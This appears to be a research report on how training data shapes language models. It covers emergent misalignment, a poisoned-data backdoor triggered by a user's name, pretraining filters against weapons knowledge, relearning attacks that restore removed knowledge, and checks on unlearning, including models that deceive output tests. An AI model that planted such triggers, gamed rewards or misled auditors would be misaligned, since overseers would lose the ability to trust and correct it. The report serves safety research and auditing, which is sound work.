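In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws and found that it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Model organisms for emergent misalignment*, the answers included encouraging users to harm themselves and saying that AI should enslave humans. Experts surveyed before publication had not expected this result.

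Other researchers soon found the effect with different data and much smaller models. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports advice caused misalignment more often than training on insecure code did. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports it after reinforcement learning too, where a model learns from rewards instead of example answers.

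*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn to give bad advice on one subject only, but researchers had to add a penalty during training to get this result. General misalignment fit the training data better and was less sensitive to small changes in the model. The paper offers this as an explanation for why training tends toward the general behavior even though every example concerns one subject.

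The share of bad examples in the training data matters too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes an experiment that varied this share in a set of 6,000 examples. The model began giving misaligned answers when the share reached somewhere between 25 and 75 percent, but a pattern in its internal activity that the researchers associate with a misaligned persona appeared at 5 percent. An auditor who measured only the answers at 5 percent would have found no influence.

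The size of the effect is uncertain. *Open problems in emergent misalignment* warns that it varies between training runs that differ only in their random seed, and that tiny changes to the test questions can change it greatly. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that the usual test found misalignment even after fine-tuning on several harmless datasets. Manual checks showed that the test counted some answers that did not fit the definition.

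A search for text resembling the malicious answers would not find the insecure code that caused them. Screening the data for harmful content is a broader check, but Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. They had an AI model write the data and gave it many attempts to get past the screen, so the result does not measure how often such data occurs in ordinary training sets.

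### Data that has an effect only in combination

Clarke and colleagues showed that training a model on suspicious data alone may not reveal how that data will affect a model trained on a larger dataset. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts from a user called Michael. An 8-billion-parameter student model fine-tuned on these poisoned lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the same model had generated for other users without the German instruction. A student fine-tuned on the combined lists answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

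More training does not explain the difference. When the student trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps, it still never answered in German. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, at most 4 percent of its answers were in German.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the student cannot tell from the poisoned lists whether the German trait goes with Michael or with the task of continuing numbers. Training favors the task, so the trait doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves Michael as the better explanation. Their simplified model gives the share of the trait that the student shows when Michael asks an ordinary question:

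L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)).

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the paper's values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. The close match to 72 percent is not evidence for the explanation, because the researchers chose the constants for illustration.

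The experiment also shows why an auditor cannot add up the influence of different parts of a dataset. Removing either the poisoned lists or the clean ones from the mixture would reduce the share of German answers from 72 percent to zero. Each set therefore has an influence of 72 percentage points, which adds up to an impossible 144. If the auditor instead tests each set alone, neither appears to have any effect.

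The same thing happened with examples of a model cheating to pass a grading test, which were paired with a system prompt asking it to cheat. After training on these examples alone, the student gave misaligned answers to 6.7 percent of unrelated questions under that prompt, up from 4.3 percent before training. When the examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest was clean, the rate was 15.7 percent. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5 percent.

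This is a problem for methods that judge data one example at a time. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) asks a language model whether an example would contribute to misalignment if someone fine-tuned a model on many examples like it. If we asked a similar question about German for the poisoned number lists, the correct answer would be "no" or "hardly at all", but the lists still create a backdoor when mixed with the right other data.

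Nobody has shown how often this happens by accident. Clarke and colleagues made all the poisoned data themselves and fine-tuned language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The smaller model also learned the German backdoor without clean data when it trained on 50,000 or more poisoned lists.

### Pretraining on texts about AI

Most of these experiments used fine-tuning, which may change a model's behavior more easily than pretraining on the same number of documents would. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether an entire category of pretraining text, texts about AI, affects how a model behaves when told that it is an AI assistant. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

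The researchers trained one model on ordinary data and another on data filtered to remove most discussion of AI. They trained two more on the ordinary data plus about 1 percent synthetic documents. For one, these documents described AI systems behaving badly, and for the other, behaving well. The researchers gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in some of the scenarios but not others.

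| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with related synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect that extended to new questions. The evidence that descriptions of bad behavior cause bad behavior is weaker, because adding more of these descriptions had no effect on the new questions. Filtering helped, but it removed most discussion of AI, good and bad. The reported error bars cover only variation between prompts, not variation between repeated training runs of the same model.

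All the models then received the same additional training to make them helpful and safe. Afterward, with a system prompt asking for helpful and safe behavior, the model with the well-behaved examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model with the badly behaved examples now also did better than the ordinary model, so an auditor who measured the influence of those examples before and after the additional training would reach opposite conclusions about whether they were harmful.

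A search could find the documents about AI, and a memorization test could show whether the model can recite any of them, but neither could show that adding 1 percent of such text would reduce misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent. The experiment doesn't identify which of the millions of synthetic documents contributed to the reduction.

Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. At that rate, repeating Zhang and colleagues' check on document rankings with two groups of 96 models would take nearly 4 million hours, and these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Tice and colleagues obtained most of the benefit by adding the documents about well-behaved AI only in the last tenth of pretraining, so an auditor could test a category of text with far less compute by repeating only that stage. That would measure the text's effect late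 in pretraining, which may differ from its effect earlier in the original run.

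## Training data and dangerous capabilities

A safety auditor wants to know whether a model can help someone cause serious harm, such as by giving a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon. None of the three claims about training data directly establishes this. Presence is the weakest evidence of the three, and influence comes closest because it concerns whether the model would lack the ability if its developer had left out certain data.

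### Why finding hazardous text settles little

If an auditor finds a hazardous technical paper in a model's training corpus, the model may still have retained nothing from it. Cooper and colleagues, for example, found no strong evidence of memorization for most of the Wikipedia passages they tested. Even a model that can recite the paper may be unable to use it to solve a practical problem or notice a mistake in an experiment.

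Even if the search finds nothing, the model could have assembled the same knowledge from harmless documents, just as the models Nadkarni and colleagues studied learned facts from documents that never stated them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from short phrases quoted in English documents. At run time, a model with a search tool can also read a paper it never trained on.

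Deciding what to search for is also hard. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and harmless science share vocabulary and concepts, so deleting one tends to damage the other. It proposes keeping the hazardous sentences, putting a special marker before each one during training, and teaching the model to refuse when the marker is missing.

Training data can still affect a model's dangerous capabilities. One document may not matter, but a developer who removes most of the material on a subject could prevent the model from learning it.

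### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to score every document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They deleted the documents that scored above a threshold, trained a model from scratch on the rest, and compared it with a model trained on the same number of unfiltered documents. They tested both models on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to such weapons but not itself dangerous.

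Accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33.

Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. The absolute effect is small, partly because the unfiltered model had little of the relevant knowledge to begin with. The study also shows that choosing a filter is hard. The classifier that best recognized harmful documents in a machine-written test set made the filter worse when the researchers added it as a second step. The resulting model's WMDP accuracy was slightly higher than the unfiltered model's.

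O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect with a much stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list that a language model had compiled from biology papers. The strict version deleted all flagged documents, 8.42 percent of the main corpus. A milder version had a classifier check the flagged documents in the last stage of training and keep the harmless ones, which reduced the deletions in that stage from 9.36 to 4.96 percent. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

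The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On biology questions from WMDP, they scored at about chance when they judged each answer separately, but better than chance when they could compare the answers.

Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models, the largest of which had 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. After document filtering, it did only as well as one trained with about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

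OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the company filtered out hazardous biology data and also cut several biology datasets by about half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but whose biology data had not been cut this way. After training both models not to refuse requests, they found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. They conclude that filtering brought no easy gains. But the difference they describe between the two models is that gpt-oss's biology datasets were halved, and half of a large biology collection may be enough for a model to learn the subject.

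### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on the excluded material, so its developer needs a safeguard that survives fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the excluded subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

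Circuit breaking, one of the later safeguards, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, even though the articles did not contain the dangerous knowledge. The same fine-tuning had no effect on what the filtered models knew. This suggests that circuit breaking hid knowledge that the filtered models had never learned.

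The resistance is modest in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that the compute to reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much, but argue that good data may be harder to get than compute. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely hazardous data would probably be harder to assemble.

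Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make excluded knowledge harder to restore. They removed medical documents from the corpus, then used some of them against the model. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed text. They measured how many millions of tokens of medical articles it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one:

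| Parameters | Documents removed | Tokens removed | Documents removed and used against the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

The combined method was about 20 times as resistant as document filtering alone at the largest model size, though the researchers used slightly different settings there. But every model recovered, and 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 percent of what the largest model had trained on.

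These figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when it predicted medical articles as well as the unfiltered model did, which it could partly achieve by learning their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with factual questions. Those models were also larger and had trained on much more text, so the unfiltered model probably set a higher standard.

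### Supplying the information in the prompt

A filtered model may be able to use information removed from its training data, without fine-tuning, if someone supplies the missing text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 biology questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but easy with a particular paper's abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so combining it with filtering defended against more kinds of attack. No defense they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

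This is a serious weakness now that models routinely search the web. When Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology, they trained it to use a browser because OpenAI had found that browsing substantially raised scores on tests of biological risk.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right text could read it without a model. This is a fair point about looking up a single fact, but it is less convincing if the model can decide what to search for, combine many papers and explain where an experiment went wrong. The questions with abstracts did not test any of these abilities.

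### Excluded data in biological models

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for models trained on DNA or protein sequences. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes the developers of two such models on what they left out. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded sequences unique to viruses and sequences from an official list of dangerous agents and toxins. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, excluding eukaryotic viruses made Evo 2 worse at predictions about human viruses.

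Few developers report doing anything similar. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards for 95 percent of the frontier language models it covered but only 1.4 percent of the other biological models.

Maiwald and colleagues ran the most thorough test of such exclusions. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. In one task, the models predicted the effects of mutations and were scored by rank correlation with laboratory results. From the smallest to the largest model, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 when the training data included viral proteins, but by only 0.071 when it didn't. For other proteins, the gain was about 0.23 either way.

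The exclusion therefore had a selective effect that grew with model size, but fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, using less than $80 of compute for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. The estimate leaves out the work of finding the data, though the data in this field is mostly public.

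Black and colleagues also restored some of Evo 2's predictive ability by fine-tuning it on the kinds of data excluded from its training, but its performance remained limited. They could not compare it with an Evo 2 trained without the exclusion because no such model exists. Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by training both versions.

The studies differ on how far a model can generalize to unseen data. When Maiwald and colleagues excluded only some groups of viruses, performance suffered mainly on those groups, so the models had not learned them from the others. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that leaving one species out of the fine-tuning data gave little protection, because the model learned enough from close relatives. These results are compatible, since species in the same genus are much more alike than viruses from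 different families. As with the hiking article and its reprints, the developer has to remove the close relatives too. Scale Labs adds in its summary that a filtered model may already contain useful signals before any fine-tuning.

### High scores from memorized test questions

An auditor can avoid these uncertainties by testing the capability directly, but test scores have their own problem with training data. If the questions and answers were in the corpus, the model may have memorized them. Suppose a model has the ability to answer a share a of the questions and has memorized the answers to a share c, regardless of their difficulty. Its score will be

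c + (1 − c) × a.

If a is 40 percent and c is 25 percent, the model scores 55 percent. An auditor who takes this score at face value would think the model is much more dangerous than it is, and might restrict it unnecessarily or conclude that a filter had failed.

Finding the benchmark in the corpus does not show that it raised the score. The benchmark-order test can provide evidence that a model trained on the published file, but the model may have retained none of the answers. The auditor needs to know how much training on the benchmark questions affected the score, and can estimate this by changing the benchmark, without retraining the model.

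One way is to write fresh questions. In the example above, the model should score 40 percent on new questions of equal difficulty. Because the new questions might be harder, the auditor should also give both sets to a model that finished training before the old questions were published. If the audited model scores 15 points lower on the new set and the older model 3 points lower, exposure probably accounts for about 12 points of the 15-point drop. Wallace and colleagues used a new benchmark, TroubleshootingBench, to test gpt-oss and its competitors on mistakes in laboratory work. No model could have trained on a published copy.

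Another way is to alter existing questions. An auditor can reword a question, reorder its answers or change a detail so that a different answer becomes correct. A model that still gives the old answer is probably remembering it. O'Brien and colleagues altered WMDP for a related reason. A model could guess many of the answers without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, and they had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50 percent. They made one version without the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and another that hid the alternatives.

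Even these versions may still contain shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on deliberately false biology documents, hoping to suppress the real knowledge further, but the filtered models' scores often rose. False documents should not teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the documents' biological language helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

A third check is to test the model on held-out tasks. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on WMDP and other public biology questions, so they needed different tests to measure the result. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on high school and college hacking challenges and kept the professional ones for the final test. They used a separate public set to decide when to stop training, after dropping a few challenges that overlapped with the others. In the protein experiments, Maiwald and colleagues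 removed test sequences that were near-duplicates of training sequences. Otherwise, they might have mistaken recall of a close relative for a general ability.

Tasks with many steps are harder to pass from memory, but their results can be harder to interpret. In April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. The model scored above all the human experts on fixed questions. It also did well on tasks where it had to act as an agent, but SecureBio considered those results less conclusive.

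Low scores can mislead too. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it not to refuse and to do better at biology, it scored above the human experts. An auditor who wants to rule out a capability has to remove refusals first.

### Filtering or direct testing

Those who favor filtering are mainly concerned with open-weight models. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, an article introducing the study, argues that refusal training and input filters could work only where the developer controls access to the model. Once the weights are public, a user can remove both, but has to find suitable data to restore missing knowledge. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes making such data harder to find by sorting pathogen data into five levels of risk and controlling access to newly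 created data. This seems promising for biological models because, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), they still struggle with cases that differ much from their training data.

Direct testing is useful because a dangerous capability matters wherever it came from. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, fine-tuned gpt-oss to match, and tested it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even this version did not reach the company's "High" level of biological or cyber risk. This is much better evidence about the model than any list of deleted documents, but it is only a lower bound on what the model could do, because another team might find better fine-tuning methods or tools. The measurement may also become outdated as tools improve.

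A developer who filters should therefore still test the finished model. The two sides disagree about whether filtering makes enough difference to rely on, and an experiment could largely settle this. It would compare two large models that differ only in whether their pretraining data included hazardous material. Both would get the same search tools and the same fine-tuning, using data that a realistic attacker could obtain, then attempt new tasks requiring several steps of practical reasoning. If the filtered model remained clearly less capable, filtering should count as a durable safeguard. If the gap disappeared, the filter would offer little protection, and regulators would have to rely on tests of the finished model. The researchers would also need to record how much it cost to assemble the fine-tuning data, since O'Brien and colleagues expect that to be the main obstacle.

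Each published experiment covers only part of this. *Deep Ignorance* compared matched models but tested them with multiple-choice questions, while OpenAI tested a much more capable model with tools but had no matching model trained on unfiltered data. The large AI companies could run the full comparison, and some may already have relevant results. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* says that several frontier models used its lists of dangerous topics for pretraining filters. But Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

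## Checking that a model has unlearned something

Filtering only helps before training. A developer who finds out later that a model trained on a patient's record, a pirated novel or a hazardous paper can try unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had not trained on that data. A developer who claims to have done this may be making any of three promises:

- The developer deleted the item and retrained the model without it.
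- The model no longer reproduces the item.
- The item no longer affects the model's behavior.

A developer can keep a promise about one of presence, memorization and influence while breaking a promise about another. A filter that blocks any output resembling the hiking article would stop the service from reproducing it, but would not change the training data or the weights. Retraining without the magazine's own page would satisfy a request to delete that page, but the new model could still reproduce the article after training on the reprints.

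*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the confusion about unlearning to the gap between removing data and preventing outputs. Research on unlearning grew largely out of the "right to be forgotten" in European privacy law, which was about removing a person's data. Chatbot developers also wanted to prevent certain outputs, and the word now covers both goals, though achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. A model retrained without someone's phone number might still produce the number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. If a user supplies a person's address and a few other details, the model might also infer that person's illness from what it learned about similar people.

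### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning produces a model that has not trained on the item at all. The simplest way is to delete the item and retrain from scratch, which costs about as much as the original training. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced a cheaper method called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. Divide the training data into separate shards and train one model on each.
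2. Give each model its shard in slices, and save a copy of the weights before adding each slice.
3. Combine the answers of all the models when someone uses the system.
4. To delete an item, return to the copy saved before the model received that item's slice, and retrain that one model from there.

With 20 equal shards, deleting one page means retraining on at most a twentieth of the data. But if the twelve reprints of the hiking article were spread over the shards at random, deleting them all would mean retraining about nine of the 20 models on average, since 20 × (1 − 0.95¹²) ≈ 9.2. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which can make the whole system less accurate, and the developer has to run all 20 models to answer one question. A developer can't apply SISA to a model that has already been trained in the usual way.

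Approximate unlearning edits the weights of the existing model. One common method, gradient difference, continues training with the loss

−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set).

The forget set contains the text the model should unlearn, the retain set contains other text it should still predict well, and α sets the balance between them. Another method, RMU, disturbs the model's internal activity when it processes text on the unwanted subject. A third trains the model on wrong answers. These methods need far less computation than retraining, but they usually come with no proof that the resulting model resembles one trained without the data, so someone has to test it.

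### Why the weights cannot prove unlearning

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor cannot find evidence of unlearning in a model's weights, because training can produce the same weights with or without a given item.

The one-weight model that illustrated influence functions shows why. Its gradient for a number z is θ − z, where θ is the weight, and a training step uses the average gradient over a small batch. That average is θ − 5 both for a batch containing 1 and 9 and for a batch containing 4 and 6, so the two batches change the weight by the same amount. If someone asked the developer to delete the 9, the developer could leave the model unchanged and say that it had trained on 4 and 6.

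Thudi and colleagues call this forging. In a real network, two batches rarely give identical updates, but large batches from the same source give similar ones because individual differences average out. If b is the batch size and σ² is the total variance of the updates from single items, the probability that a batch's update differs from the average update by at least ε is at most

σ² / (bε²).

Thudi and colleagues use this bound to prove that, for any error tolerance above zero, there are datasets whose entire training record a developer could reproduce with completely different data. They also tried forging single training steps for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They drew random batches that left out one image and picked the batch whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the resulting weights and the original ones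 was only about 10⁻⁶.

A training log doesn't solve the problem by itself. The log records the weights at each stage and the data used to get to the next one, and an auditor checks it by repeating the steps. The auditor has to accept small errors because different hardware rounds numbers differently. A dishonest developer with the original log could keep all the weights and replace only the batches that contain the deleted item.

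Later work suggests that such a forgery would be hard to hide from a careful auditor. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that the errors left by existing forging methods are often several orders of magnitude larger than those from repeating an honest training step. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that the chance of randomly sampling an item that works as a forgery is vanishingly small unless someone engineers the data. These results make training logs more useful as evidence, but an auditor without a log still has nothing to compare the final weights with.

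An audit should therefore examine how the developer produced the new model. Forging depends on the developer's freedom to choose the batches, so the auditor could require a commitment to the remaining data and then supply the random seed that sets the starting weights and data order. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs of the unlearning process, with defenses against two published forging methods. Thudi and colleagues add that proving the computation isn't enough if the developer can substitute data made to imitate the deleted item. The auditor also needs to know where the data came from.

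### Comparing membership scores with retrained models

When an auditor can't check the process, the closest substitute is to compare the unlearned model with models that never trained on the item. If a membership test can't distinguish them, the unlearning method does well by that measure. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) found that the result depends heavily on the test.

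Most studies had used one decision rule for all items, which can be misleading. Suppose models that never trained on two pages have a loss of 2 on one and 3 on the other, while the unlearned model has a loss of 2.5 on both. The average loss matches, but the loss on each page is off by 0.5, which a test designed for that page could detect.

One study trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of a standard photo collection, then had each model separately unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images, producing 10,240 unlearned models. It adapted the likelihood ratio attack to compare each image's scores in models that had unlearned it with its scores in models that had never trained on it.

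Before unlearning, both kinds of test identified members with more than 78 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. After the two best unlearning methods, the average-case test's accuracy fell below 55 percent, but the per-image test's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. For example, if the average-case test scored 55 percent, the per-image test would score 60 to 65 percent. The average-case test alone would therefore make the unlearning look more successful than it was.

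The results for language were worse. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 they had written or generated: random strings, invented private details and false answers. They then tried to make the model unlearn each group. The stronger test's accuracy stayed above 80 percent for everything except the random strings. Those were hardest to detect after two passes of unlearning, but further passes made them easy to detect again because their loss had become unnaturally high. An auditor who checked only that the loss had gone up would have missed this.

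Unlearning also affected people who had not asked for it. With one method, the test became better at identifying nearly 70 percent of the retained images, probably because the method trained on them again. Hayes and colleagues published these results in 2024, before the newest unlearning methods, but their criticism of average-case tests applies to any method.

This comparison requires many retrained models, which rules it out for a large commercial system. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, notes that studies of large language models therefore rely on indirect measures and benchmarks. Any test of outputs also relies on the provider's honesty. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) found that deceptive responses from image classifiers passed output tests about 97 percent of the time, even though the models' internal representations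 had not changed. Comparing those representations before and after unlearning gave the correct result in 95 to 99 percent of cases.

### Extraction and question answering

A model that passes an extraction test may still have memorized the text. Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of the hiking passage from one in ten thousand to one in a billion. Few people would make the three billion attempts needed to extract it, but a matched comparison would still detect the memorization, because comparable passages the model never saw have probabilities below one in 10¹⁵.

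To find out whether a model has lost knowledge as well as wording, researchers ask it questions. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on WMDP, TOFU and MUSE, and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes several newer benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model should lose | What the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Knowledge related to dangerous weapons and cyberattacks | Multiple-choice questions on real hazards |
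| TOFU | Biographies of 200 invented authors | Facts the model could not have learned elsewhere |
| MUSE | News articles and books | Tests of memorized text |
| RWKU | Real-world knowledge, with no list of the texts that taught it | 11,379 questions about related knowledge the model should keep |
| Eval-DU | Individual facts | A check on whether the model can deduce a removed fact from others |

Results are hard to compare because studies combine these benchmarks with different methods and scores. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) brought eight methods and ten measures into one framework to make comparison easier.

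A model can fail one version of a question and answer another. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) asks the WMDP questions with varied prompts designed to get around safeguards, and reports the highest accuracy any of them achieves. This is a better measure of what an attacker could get, but a prompt can itself supply information. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier attack that used a computer search to find a 100-token prompt. With about 32,000 possible tokens at each position, such a prompt can carry roughly 1,500 bits. The attack reached 55 percent accuracy on about 1,300 questions with four options each. Encoding that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits, so the prompt could in principle have supplied them all.

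The calculation shows only that the prompt could have contained the answers. Feng and colleagues also found a prompt that raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. They conclude that the prompt gave the model new knowledge, but part of the gain may have come from helping the model use knowledge it already had. Either way, an auditor should try the same prompt on a model that never had the knowledge.

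### Relearning from related facts

If unlearning has only suppressed a model's knowledge of a subject, a little more training can restore it. Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 example in which the unlearning method RMU reduced a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4 to 29.9 percent, not far above guessing. Fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set then raised it to 62.4 percent.

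An auditor who fine-tunes a model on the facts it was meant to forget would teach it those facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by dividing the facts into two groups. They make the model unlearn both, retrain it on one, and test it on the other. The facts have to be independent, so that nobody could work out the second group from the first.

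Their definition of removal is stricter than failing to answer. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the information only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training data had said so, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

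Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. They measured the recovery rate:

accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For knowledge from pretraining, such as the dates of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for all three methods tested: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. This rate somewhat exaggerates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65 percent on four-option questions and the unlearned model recovered to 57 percent, the rate would be 88 percent, but the model would have regained only 80 percent of its advantage over guessing. Even so, most of the knowledge would never have been removed.

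The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. Recovery rates were below 35 percent after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers, but stayed high after RMU. Facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which add invented facts this way, may therefore make unlearning methods look more effective than they are on knowledge from pretraining.

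As a control, a model that had never trained on any of the birthdays was given the same retraining. It scored at most 31.2 percent, so the first group of birthdays revealed little about the second. Feng and colleagues ran a similar check on a multiple-choice version of TOFU and got the opposite result. They used Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, and found that training it on questions about some of the invented authors clearly improved its answers about others. A relearning test on those questions could therefore make a model seem to have hidden knowledge it never had.

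The test can also miss hidden knowledge. Feng and colleagues found that relearning usually took fewer examples when they had the same format as the unlearning data, so an auditor who picks the wrong format may see little recovery. Deeb and Roger point out that an unlearning method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so retraining on some facts might not expose the others. Their test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which can't be divided into independent facts.

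Newer methods resist relearning better. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers made a model unlearn facts on five topics, then retrained it on two of them. It answered only 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 training steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. In a related test, a competing method's score rose to 58 percent. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's test and also reports much lower recovery with its own method on WMDP's cybersecurity questions.

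These results show that the 88 percent from 2024 is not a limit on what unlearning can achieve. But they come from the developers of the methods, and a high benchmark score does not guarantee that a model has unlearned the facts. *BLADE* (2026) had the best combined score on one TOFU test, 0.962 out of 1 against 0.941 for the next best method, but relearning damaged both. The relearning test trained the models on the forget set itself, so some of the recovery was new learning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) ran a similar test but included a model retrained without the facts, which shows how fast new learning alone would be. Models unlearned with its method recovered the facts more slowly than those unlearned with older methods, but still faster than the retrained model learned them.

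### An invented case

Suppose the hiking magazine also publishes a guide to 200 mountain springs. The guide tells readers to boil the water for five minutes and gives each spring's altitude, which the magazine's staff measured and nobody else has published. A developer trains a model on the guide without permission, then applies an approximate unlearning method and announces that the model has unlearned it.

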